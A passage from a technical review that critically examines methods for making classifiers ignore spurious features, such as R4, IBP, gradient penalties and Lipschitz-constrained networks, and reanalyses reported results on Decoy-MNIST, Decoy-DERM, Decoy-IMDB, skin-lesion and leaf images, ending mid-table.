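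The measure makes sense in the research they build on, which is about keeping explanations stable. Dombrowski and colleagues, for instance, bounded how far someone could alter a gradient explanation by manipulating the input. A constant gradient is ideal for that purpose, but a model with a constant gradient can still rely on a shortcut. The model $f = c + 5n$ has a nuisance gradient of 5 everywhere, so the change in its gradient is zero and the printed algorithms would not penalise it, even though adding a full-strength patch would still raise its score by 5.

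Two repairs are easy. Cert-R4 already has an interval for each derivative, so it could penalise whichever end is further from zero. It could also add the ordinary gradient penalty, because the gradient's size anywhere in the region is at most its size at the example plus the largest change. The text versions do use the size, and the released code for images may as well. Whatever the code does, Ghitu and colleagues report good accuracies, which suggests that their networks seldom escaped in this way.

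The search in Adv-R4, as printed, has two more problems. First, it starts at the example itself, where the change in the gradient is zero and standard software returns a zero slope for its absolute value, so the search would never move. A random start would solve this. Second, the gradient of a logit in a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so the search has no slope to follow. Wicker and colleagues ran a similar search as a baseline and had to replace the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation. The image networks that Ghitu and colleagues trained from scratch use ReLUs. Their search could still work if it uses the gradient of the loss or of a class probability, which varies within a region.

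### Does a bound on the gradient suffice?

Suppose the nuisance gradient is never longer than $g$ within the radius $\kappa$. Moving the nuisance along a straight line changes the output by the slope accumulated on the way, so

$$|f(c, n + \delta) - f(c, n)| \le g\,\|\delta\| \le g\kappa .$$

This is the mean value inequality, and it directly gives regional robustness with a tolerance of $g\kappa$. It does not use second derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

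Ghitu and colleagues use a longer derivation, which expands the output in a Taylor series, and get $g\kappa(1 + \tfrac12\kappa)$. The extra term comes from their incorrect claim that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, the slope of $\sin(kz)/k$ is $\cos(kz)$, which never exceeds 1 in size, but the function's second derivative reaches $k$ in size, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. Their final bound still holds because it is looser than $g\kappa$.

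The mistake does affect their case against combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty. IBP-Ex bounds the output over the whole region, so its bound already includes any effect of curvature there, yet they argue that the combination overlooks the contribution of curvature.

The sine function also shows that R4 is stricter than regional robustness. With $k = 100$, the output never changes by more than 0.02, but the slope reaches 1. R4 would penalise these harmless oscillations as heavily as a constant slope of 1, which would change the output by fifty times as much over a distance of 1.

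Their other theoretical argument compares the weights that IBP-Ex and R4 allow in a linear regression. The bound for IBP-Ex contains the square root of the number of nuisance features, but the previous section showed that this factor disappears once all the features may move together. The bound for R4 limits the length of the vector of nuisance weights to $\tau$, the largest change in the output. But if the nuisance can move a distance $\kappa$ in any direction, the largest change is exactly $\kappa$ times that length, so the length is $\tau/\kappa$, however the model was trained. For example, with a single nuisance weight of 2 and a $\kappa$ of 0.1, $\tau$ is 0.2, a tenth of the weight it is supposed to limit. Limiting the output change in a linear model is therefore equivalent to limiting the gradient.

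A more plausible advantage of R4 is that it penalises the nuisance gradient however large the classification margin is. IBP-Ex acts through the worst-case classification loss, so it has little effect once that loss is low. A network can reach a low loss by building a large margin from the core input while still depending on the nuisance, which may be why the certified network of Heo and colleagues kept a large nuisance gradient on Decoy MNIST. But R4 penalises the absolute gradient, so a network can still lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to all inputs, as with the ordinary gradient penalty.

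### Gradient fragility

Wicker and colleagues define the fragility of a gradient, feature by feature, as the gap between the largest and the smallest value that the derivative takes in a region $T$:

$$\phi_j = \max_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x') - \min_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x').$$

Certified gradient fragility is the width of the interval that the backward pass produces for that derivative. It is an upper bound on the true fragility. Ghitu and colleagues evaluate their networks by its average over the masked features.

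A certified fragility of zero proves that the model is linear in the region. Wicker and colleagues trained networks to minimise this quantity, and when they took this to the extreme on a two-dimensional toy problem, they got a linear classifier. IBP training, which trains on worst-case predictions, also reduces fragility. On chest X-rays, it lowered the average from 10.2 to 0.026, still about a hundred times the value they reached by minimising fragility directly.

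Low fragility does not prove that the model ignores the nuisance, since $f = c + 5n$ has a fragility of zero. One also needs the gradient at the example. If its nuisance part has entries $g_j$ and the certified fragilities are $\bar\phi_j$, then moving each nuisance feature by at most $\kappa$ changes the output by at most

$$\kappa \sum_j \big(|g_j| + \bar\phi_j\big).$$

The sum matters because a small average can still allow a large change in the output. If a patch has 7,500 colour values, each with zero gradient at the example and a certified fragility of 0.01, the bound allows the output to change by up to 75 within a radius of 1. High certified fragility doesn't prove much either, because the intervals may be loose. Halving every logit also halves the measure, so Ghitu and colleagues compare the fragility of the nuisance gradient with that of the core gradient as well.

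In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) attribute fragility to curvature and report that penalising curvature explicitly makes training about four times as slow. They propose training with a larger learning rate instead. Under idealised assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, they prove that this lowers the curvature with respect to the input, and in their experiments, it made gradients more stable with almost no extra computation. But the learning rate, like weight decay, affects core and nuisance inputs alike, and lower curvature does not make the nuisance gradient small.

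### What global robustness would need

The largest gradient in a region is also the region's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance. R4 thus penalises a Lipschitz constant that covers only nuisance directions and only the surroundings of the training examples. A limit that held for every input would satisfy

$$|f(c, n) - f(c, n')| \le L_n \|n - n'\| \quad \text{for all } c, n, n'.$$

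The model is globally robust only if $L_n$ is small compared with the distance the nuisance can move. A patch of 7,500 colour values, each between 0 and 1, can move up to $\sqrt{7500}$, or about 87. Keeping the change in the output within 0.5 therefore requires an $L_n$ of about 0.006. Imposing that limit in every direction would also make the model almost unresponsive to the lesion.

If the nuisance always occupies the same inputs, a simple solution is to multiply those inputs by 0.005 before they enter a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The output can then change by at most 0.005 per unit of nuisance, while the limit for the core stays at 1. Multiplying by zero removes the nuisance inputs entirely. This would have worked for the iris measurements that Ross and colleagues mixed into their tumour data, though other features can carry the same information as a deleted one. For a patch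 that can appear anywhere in a photograph, someone would need to know where it is at test time. A second model could find and erase the patches, but any it missed would still act as a shortcut for the main model.

### Networks with a Lipschitz limit

The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer with weights $W$, the constant is the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so for $K$ layers

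$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2 .$$

The length-preserving layers from the section on robust training, which widened IBP's intervals 32-fold, each have a norm of 1, so the product of their norms is also 1. But the product can also be a loose bound. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their combined norm is 1, but the product of their norms is 4.

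Once $L$ is known, a version of the margin bound from the previous section can certify a prediction in one forward pass. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the guaranteed radius as $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, where $M$ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. A large lead therefore guarantees only a small radius if $L$ is also large. On one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with $L = 1$ had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

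To keep $L$ small, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) adds to the loss a penalty on the product of norms. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) constrains the constant of the whole network at once. This is more accurate, but the optimisation problem grows too large for big networks, so the method breaks it into smaller random projections, layer by layer. One can also compute a constant for a region instead of the whole input space. On handwritten digits, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtained guaranteed radii 6.14 times as large on average as those from the simple product. A regional constant is tighter because it excludes steep slopes elsewhere, but it guarantees robustness only within that region.

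### LipNeXt in detail

LipNeXt, the model of Hu and colleagues, is the largest of these networks. Its linear layers are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product of their norms stays at 1. An ordinary training step adds a correction to each matrix, which would make the matrices no longer orthogonal. The optimiser instead applies a small rotation to each matrix, and it restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the data.

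Hu and colleagues also had to replace convolutions, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Each block in LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, mixes them again, and takes the absolute value of some of the results. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs.

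The table gives results for models trained without extra images. The distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each radius.

| Dataset | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
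| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 108/255 | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2% of ImageNet at a radius of 1. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at that radius from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going deeper than 32 layers added little.

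These radii are tiny compared with the changes a nuisance can cause. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is more than the largest radius in the table. The guarantee is "global" only in the sense of the common definition given earlier, which compares nearby inputs, so it covers every input but not every value of the nuisance. *Position* (2025) uses a version of that definition that exempts inputs on which the model abstains.

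The approach also excludes most language models. Standard attention, the core mechanism of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also warn that errors in the program that computes a certificate can make it invalid. One common way of estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the guaranteed radius too large. Researchers also found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a widely used training method. These flaws let them build a model with certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

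### A certificate for the whole domain

Gradient intervals offer another way to prove global robustness. Instead of a small interval around a training example, one starts with the full range of every input, core and nuisance alike, and runs the forward and backward passes once. If the derivative with respect to each nuisance feature $j$ never exceeds $g_j$ in size, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1, then for every core input

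$$|f(c, n) - f(c, n')| \le \sum_j g_j .$$

This covers images outside the training set. It works only if the nuisance always occupies the same features. It also starts from the widest possible intervals, so in most networks nearly every ReLU would be undecided.

Wicker and colleagues came close to such a proof for MNIST. They trained small fully connected networks to have low gradient fragility, and certified that no possible image could produce a gradient resembling a bright square in a corner. Each increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. The certificate covers the pattern of the gradient, not its size in the corner. A gradient of 1 at every pixel would pass because it looks nothing like a bright square, even though the network would be as sensitive to the corner as to the digit. To show that the network ignores the corner, the same intervals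 would have to keep the corner derivatives near zero.

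## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test these methods by planting a shortcut. They add a nuisance that predicts the label to every training example, then remove the correlation in the test set. Because they know which features belong to the nuisance, the masks are perfect, and the drop in test accuracy shows how much the network relied on the shortcut. In real-world data, the same drop could come from harder test images or from a nuisance that nobody masked.

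### A classifier in two dimensions

Heo and colleagues began with points in a plane, using the horizontal coordinate as the core input and the vertical coordinate as the nuisance. A classifier that ignores the nuisance therefore has vertical boundaries between its classes. They fitted a three-layer network to the points in three ways. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), gives the strength of the gradient penalty as 100.

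With this penalty and almost no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical around every training point but curved overall, so a large vertical move could carry a point into the other class even though a small one left the output unchanged. Raising the weight-decay coefficient to 1 straightened the boundary. IBP produced a nearly vertical pair of lines without needing the weight decay.

This matches the Gaussian-process analysis, in which zero derivatives at the training points removed the shortcut only when the function was smooth. But the evidence is a set of plots from one dataset with a single nuisance feature, which is the easiest case for interval bounds. The correct rule is also so simple that heavy smoothing does little harm, which may not be true for images.

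### Two versions of Decoy-MNIST

In the original Decoy-MNIST of Ross and colleagues, the grey corner patch measures 4 by 4, or 16 of the image's 784 pixels. In the training images, its shade for the digit $y$ is $255 - 25y$. Ghitu and colleagues used this corner version.

Heo and colleagues made the decoy much larger. Half of each image contains the digit, and the other half a simple colour feature that reveals the label. The two halves swap places at random. In the test set, the decoy corresponds to a different, randomly chosen label. The table shows average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst group, which in the half-image version is the digit that the network classifies least accurately.

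| Training method | Half-image, average | Half-image, worst | Corner, average | Corner, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1% | 10.5% | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 29.5% | 19.5% | – | – |
| PGD | 67.6% | 51.4% | – | – |
| IBP | 68.1% | 47.6% | 89.7% | 83.7% |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% | – | – |
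| IBP plus gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| Rand-R4 | – | – | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Adv-R4 | – | – | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Cert-R4 | – | – | 97.0% | 94.7% |

The size of the decoy explains part of the difference between the two versions, but its position probably matters too. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corner pixels contain almost no information about the digit. A network can remove the corner shortcut for every image by setting its weights on those pixels to zero. In the half-image version, every pixel belongs to the digit in some images and to the decoy in others, so the network can't safely ignore any fixed set of pixels and has to work out which half of each image contains the digit.

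On the corner version, the gap between the gradient penalty and IBP is well within the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2 points for the worst group. Adding the two methods gains only a few points. Cert-R4, which bounds the nuisance gradient throughout a region, has a clearer lead. Ghitu and colleagues did not test Cert-R4 on the harder half-image version, where the sums of two methods did best.

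Ross and colleagues had recovered the full accuracy of about 96% on the corner version with the gradient penalty and a smaller network. The penalty's 92.2% here may therefore be partly due to tuning or to which output was differentiated.

Tuning also helped in the half-image experiments, where Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the label. Someone whose data contains a real shortcut often has no such images and would have to choose the penalty strength and the radius in some other way.

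### Why adding the two methods helps so much

On the half-image version, neither the penalty nor robust training got much above 50% accuracy on the worst digit, but combining them gave 95% or more. Heo and colleagues explain this with the gradients they measured at training images. The median decoy gradient was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with robust training (IBP), but it was larger relative to the digit gradient with the penalty.

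On this account, the penalty suppressed sensitivity to both halves of the image, while IBP kept the network sensitive to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy. Adding the two together made both the decoy gradient and the ratio small. In the earlier version of the paper, strengthening the penalty usually had the same effect as strengthening weight decay, which fits the idea that the penalty smooths the network in all directions.

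The size of the decoy gradient cannot explain the accuracy by itself. If these are gradients of logits, dividing every logit by 3,000 would reduce 6.7 to about 0.002 without changing any prediction. The ratio is more informative, but IBP's ratio was already a fifth of the penalty's, and the two methods scored about the same. Both measurements also come from training images, where the decoy still matches the label, so they don't show how the network behaves once the decoy changes.

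A sensitivity test gives more direct evidence. Heo and colleagues varied the penalty strength and the PGD radius separately:

| Penalty strength | PGD radius | Average | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| 0 | 3 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 75.5% | 57.2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
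| 5 | 3 | 91.6% | 87.6% |

With a radius of 0.0001, PGD hardly changes the image, so the first row shows practically the effect of the gradient penalty alone. A radius of 0.1 did not help, but a radius of 1 raised the worst digit's accuracy by more than 50 points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers every decoy that can appear in the test set. This is some of the best evidence that a model made insensitive at the training images can still be sensitive to large changes, and that training on large changes corrects this.

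The table also shows that a large radius is not enough without the penalty. A radius of 3 alone gave 51.4%, and other radii between 1 and 5 gave between 40% and 59%. Adding a penalty of strength 0.1 raised the 51.4% to 94.2%. This is probably because PGD has trouble finding the worst decoys when so many pixels can change, and the penalty keeps the decoy gradient small, which limits the harm from decoys that PGD misses.

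The earlier version of the paper offers another reason for the gain with IBP. IBP training starts with a very small radius, so the network can learn the shortcut before the radius is large enough to discourage it, and the shortcut may then be hard to unlearn. The penalty discourages the shortcut from the first step. This could well explain the gain with IBP, but the gain with PGD was just as large, and Heo and colleagues describe the growing radius only for IBP.

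A penalty that fails alone can still improve PGD. On the worst digit, a penalty on integrated gradients scored 17.6% and one on contextual decomposition scored 10.0%, while PGD scored 51.4%. Adding the integrated gradients penalty to PGD raised its score to 62.1%, and adding the contextual decomposition penalty raised it to 64.2%. The gain was negligible in a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into tiles and uses attention to weigh them against each other. There, adding a penalty on the attention given to the decoy raised PGD's score on the worst digit only from 37.4% to 39.4%.

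### The same result for two methods

The penalty's score on the half-image version is uncertain because the paper reports two different results. The main results list 72.5% on average and 46.2% for the worst digit. In the sensitivity test, the highlighted row for the penalty alone, with a strength of 10, lists 64.1% and 28.1%. The main results list these same figures for group DRO, the worst-group training objective of Sagawa and colleagues, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 for each.

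Two different methods are very unlikely to agree this closely, so one of the rows probably contains a copying error. The error may be in the penalty's row, because it does not fit the rows around it, where the penalty averaged 39.2% at strength 5 and 49.1% at strength 20.

Even without the suspicious row, the other rows range from 39% to 50%, far below 72.5%. Weight decay might explain the gap. Heo and colleagues tuned it together with the penalty for the main results, over values from 0.0001 to 10, but may have held it fixed in the sensitivity test. The paper's released code, *robust mlx*, records the searches and the best settings in a configuration file, so someone could rerun the penalty to check.

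PGD beats the penalty by 5 points on the worst digit if 46.2% is the correct figure, and by 23 points if 28.1% is correct. Combining the two methods has a large advantage in either case.

### Decoy-DERM

Ghitu and colleagues built Decoy-DERM from DermMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images, by adding a coloured patch to a corner of each image. The patch's colour depends on the diagnosis in the training set but not in the test set. The patches are larger than those in the corner version of Decoy-MNIST. The network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, whose sizes imply that the images are 64 by 64 pixels.

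| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 48.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Penalty on the SmoothGrad average | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| IBP | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| Rand-R4 | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| Cert-R4 | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Ordinary training did no better than guessing between the two diagnoses. Cert-R4 led by about six points on average, and the other methods were close together.

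The worst-group accuracies are probably too high. The worst group cannot do better than the average in any single run, so if the two accuracies are nearly equal when averaged over many runs, they must be nearly equal in each run and vary by similar amounts. But for the gradient penalty, the standard deviation is 1.7 points for the average accuracy and 8.8 for the worst group. Ghitu and colleagues probably averaged each group's accuracy over the runs and then picked the lower one, whereas Heo and colleagues say that they averaged the worst accuracy of each run.

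If the two groups are the two diagnoses, the second method would give roughly 61% for the penalty and 74% for Cert-R4, whose worst group has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Cert-R4 would still lead, by a slightly wider margin.

### Planted words in film reviews

Decoy-IMDB applies the idea to text. The IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, and the model must classify each as positive or negative. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position in each test review.

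The methods for images need changes to work on text because a word cannot move by a small amount. BERT, the pretrained language model in these experiments, first converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss can be differentiated with respect to these numbers. The gradient penalty for text penalises the size of this gradient for the suspicious tokens in a review. The list of suspicious words comes from an automatic method for finding words that predict the label for the wrong reasons.

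The other methods replace words instead of adding noise. The SmoothGrad version replaces a set percentage of all tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and averages the gradients over several altered copies. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 replace only suspicious words. Rand-R4 picks the replacements at random, while Adv-R4 searches for the ones that give the largest gradient.

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
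|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Penalty on the SmoothGrad average | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8% | 83.0% |

If the groups are combinations of sentiment and planted word, the model in the first row follows only the planted word, so it is right exactly when that word matches the review's sentiment.

Adv-R4 leads by a wide margin on this dataset, and the loss gradient suggests why. A model that relies on "spielberg" soon becomes confidently correct on every positive training review, so the loss gradient there is close to zero and the ordinary penalty has little effect. If "jonah" replaces "spielberg", the same model becomes confidently wrong and the gradient is large. As long as both words are on the list, Adv-R4 will tend to find this swap, while Rand-R4 finds it only by chance. The swap is also the full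 change that appears in the test set, so this is another case where training on large changes helped.

The results vary a lot between runs. The standard deviation for the worst group is 19.7 points with the gradient penalty and 12.3 with Adv-R4, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

### Gradient fragility

Ghitu and colleagues also measured certified gradient fragility, the width of an interval guaranteed to contain each derivative when the nuisance features change. The table gives averages over the nuisance features and over the core features. For the core average, they let the core features change instead of the nuisance features.

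| Training method | Decoy-MNIST, nuisance | Decoy-MNIST, core | Decoy-DERM, nuisance | Decoy-DERM, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 497 | 332 | 6,742 | 7,919 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 | 5,763 | 5,812 |
| IBP | 5.6 | 8.7 | 2,979 | 3,715 |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 3.4 | 6.4 | 2,892 | 3,685 |
| Rand-R4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 3,790 | 3,800 |
| Adv-R4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 3,505 | 3,559 |
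| Cert-R4 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 1.3 | 454 |

On Decoy-MNIST, every method except Cert-R4 cut the fragility of the core features by a factor of about 40 or 50. They cut the fragility of the nuisance features more, but most of the reduction affected the whole image, as expected from weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues trained Cert-R4 without weight decay on this dataset. Cert-R4 left the core gradient freer to vary, which may be why it classified digits more accurately.

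On Decoy-DERM, fragility is a poor measure of how much a network relies on the patch. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points, while the fragility of the nuisance fell only from 6,742 to 5,763. After seven layers, the intervals are probably too loose to give much information about the true gradients. Cert-R4's very low fragility values are a real guarantee but weak evidence that it works better than the other methods, because its training loss penalises almost the same quantity.

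### Weight decay and the share of masks

Drawing masks takes time, so Ghitu and colleagues tested how many are necessary. They first reduced the share of training images with masks, keeping every other setting fixed. To their surprise, accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They then varied the weight decay as well.

On the corner version of Decoy-MNIST, the older methods lost accuracy quickly when the weight decay moved away from its tuned value, and Adv-R4 did so to a lesser degree. The share of masks made no difference to any of these methods. For Cert-R4, weight decay hardly mattered, and accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks.

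The tests included training without masks, where the penalty and the robust loss have no effect. If the older methods did as well without masks as with them, ordinary training with the right weight decay would match the gradient penalty's 85%. The 22.4% reported above for ordinary training comes from a network without any regularisation, so comparing with it exaggerates what the penalty achieves. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may be the main control on robustness in many earlier methods, or at least indispensable to them.

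Weight decay removed this shortcut, but stronger weight decay lowered accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. The design of the patch may explain the difference. The patch's shade differs by only 25 of 255 grey levels between neighbouring digits, so telling the ten shades apart from 16 pixels requires large weights. Weight decay discourages large weights, and the network can classify the digit itself with smaller ones. The water and land backgrounds in Waterbirds are much easier to tell apart. The corner version may therefore be an unusually favourable test for any method that smooths the network.

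This also affects the main experiment on mask shares, in which Ghitu and colleagues lowered the weight decay in proportion to the number of masks to isolate the masks' effect. The gradient penalty and IBP got worse quickly as masks became scarce, while Cert-R4 kept its accuracy as long as some masks remained. The reduced weight decay probably caused most of the older methods' decline, since their performance did not depend on the share of masks when weight decay stayed fixed.

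On Decoy-DERM, accuracy fell slightly for most methods when fewer masks were available. Weight decay remained one of the most important settings. Too much weight decay can outweigh the penalty on irrelevant inputs, and too little can make that penalty hard to minimise.

Cert-R4's success with few masks is plausible on these datasets because the patch always appears in one of four places. A network that learns to ignore a corner in some images ignores it in all of them, at least if it has separate weights for each pixel. Ross and colleagues had found something similar with their two planted colour rules, where 50 masked examples were enough if every batch included some. They also found a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks at which the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a moderate number of masks may weaken a shortcut without removing it.

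Masks can also reduce the data needed. In the same colour task, ordinary training took almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, while a mask on everything except the corners cut this to fewer than 100. But when Ross and colleagues masked the corners instead, accuracy was lower than without masks unless the training set was large. The remaining rule, which compares the top-middle pixels, allows many more colour combinations and is probably harder to learn.

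### Faulty masks and deeper networks

Ghitu and colleagues damaged the masks for R4 by enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly, or moving them far from the patch. Enlarging did the most harm, because a mask that is too big also makes the network less sensitive to the core. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy-DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking had very little effect.

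The last result is surprising because the patch has a single colour, so even one uncovered pixel reveals the label. It may have been hard for the network to rely on so few pixels, since it would need a larger weight on each. A natural nuisance with a sharper or brighter edge could behave differently. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number.

They also varied the depth of the networks. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up better than the gradient penalty and IBP, in some cases by 40 points of worst-group accuracy, as with three layers on Decoy-MNIST. Cert-R4 was best with the architecture they had tuned it on, but its accuracy dropped rapidly when they added or removed layers. Interval bounds become looser with depth, which could explain the loss in deeper networks but not in shallower ones, so Cert-R4 probably needs retuning for each architecture. Cert-R4's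 gradient fragility stayed close to zero throughout, so a network can have a guarantee that its gradient barely changes with the nuisance and still classify the core input badly.

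## Tests on nuisances that occur in real data

When a nuisance occurs naturally, researchers can't be sure that they know every shortcut or that a mask covers the whole nuisance. Heo et al. and Ghitu et al. tested their methods on the same three sources of real photographs: skin lesions, plant leaves and a small part of ImageNet.

### The three image sets

The skin photographs are ISIC images, some of which contain coloured patches. Heo and colleagues used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions, with masks from Rieger and colleagues. Only images with a patch have a mask. The main test compares groups of photographs without altering the patches. A network that relies on patches treats their absence as a sign of cancer, so the shortcut misleads it on benign lesions without a patch.

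The leaf photographs come from *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). About half of the leaves have Cercospora leaf spot, a disease that causes black spots, and the network must tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. Ordinary networks learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the software-generated masks cover the background. Heo and colleagues had no test photographs from outside the laboratory, so they filled the background of every test image with one colour, the average over the training set. This is a large change to the nuisance, but it is the same change in every image.

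Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, made masks for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they found the five units near the output of an adversarially trained network that best predict the class. Five online workers looked at images that strongly activate each unit and judged whether it responds to the object itself (core) or to a separate object or the background (spurious). The majority vote classed 4,370 units as core and 630 as spurious. Each mask shows where in an image a unit is active. Other workers checked whether a unit's masks highlight the same thing in different images. The masks did so for 96% of the core units and 87% of the spurious ones.

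The same feature can be core for one class and a nuisance for another. Mountains are a nuisance for "alpine ibex" and "marmot" but core for "volcano", so a classifier of all 1,000 classes should not be globally robust to them. The mask depends on the label, which is not available when the network is in use. Heo and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by using only six classes, including gorilla and dragonfly, with about 600 images.

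### Worst-group accuracy on skin and leaves

The table compares Heo and colleagues' (2023) worst-group accuracies with Ghitu and colleagues' (2025). The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Training method | Skin, 2023 | Skin, 2025 | Leaves, 2023 | Leaves, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
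| Penalty on the SmoothGrad average | – | 64.6 ± 10.5 | – | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 55.2 ± 6.6 | – | 64.5 ± 0.3 | – |
| PGD | 64.4 ± 4.3 | – | 78.5 ± 0.3 | – |
| IBP | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 67.5 ± 1.1 | – | 76.7 ± 2.8 | – |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | – | 78.2 ± 4.5 | – | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
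| Adv-R4 | – | 66.7 ± 1.9 | – | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | – | 71.5 ± 9.2 | – | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Heo and colleagues ran each method three times, so a gap between two methods is unlikely to be chance only if it is at least about two and a half times the larger standard deviation. By that rule, their results on leaves are solid. PGD and IBP, with or without the gradient penalty, beat the penalty alone, which beats ordinary training. Adding the penalty to IBP gained about six points, but adding it to PGD gained nothing.

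The results on skin are much weaker. IBP and the two combinations beat ordinary training by 8 to 12 points, and those gaps are reliable, but the penalty's gain over ordinary training is not, and neither is any method's lead over the penalty.

By the same rule, few differences in the 2025 results are clear. On the skin data, the penalty clearly beats ordinary training, and Rand-R4 clearly beats the penalty, by 15 points. IBP, the combination and the other two versions of R4 have no clear lead over the penalty. On the leaf data, the only clear differences are the leads of Adv-R4 and Cert-R4 over ordinary training. The penalty's 12-point gain there is smaller than its standard deviation of 20.6 points.

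The order of the methods is more convincing than most of the individual gaps. In every column, the four methods that both papers tested rank, from worst to best, as ordinary training, the penalty, IBP, and IBP with the penalty. The two papers share two authors and much of their data, so these aren't four independent confirmations, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent order.

The versions of R4 were not consistent in this way. Rand-R4 came first on skin but did worse than IBP on leaves. Its worst-group accuracy on leaves varied by 29 points, while its average accuracy varied by only 8, so the network probably predicted "healthy" too often in some runs and "diseased" too often in others. If Ghitu and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy over the runs before picking the worst, as they seem to have done for Decoy-DERM, the worst-group accuracy in a typical run was probably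 closer to 45% than to 66%.

### More missed cancers

Worst-group accuracy on skin also hides a trade-off, which appears when Heo and colleagues list the groups separately:

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
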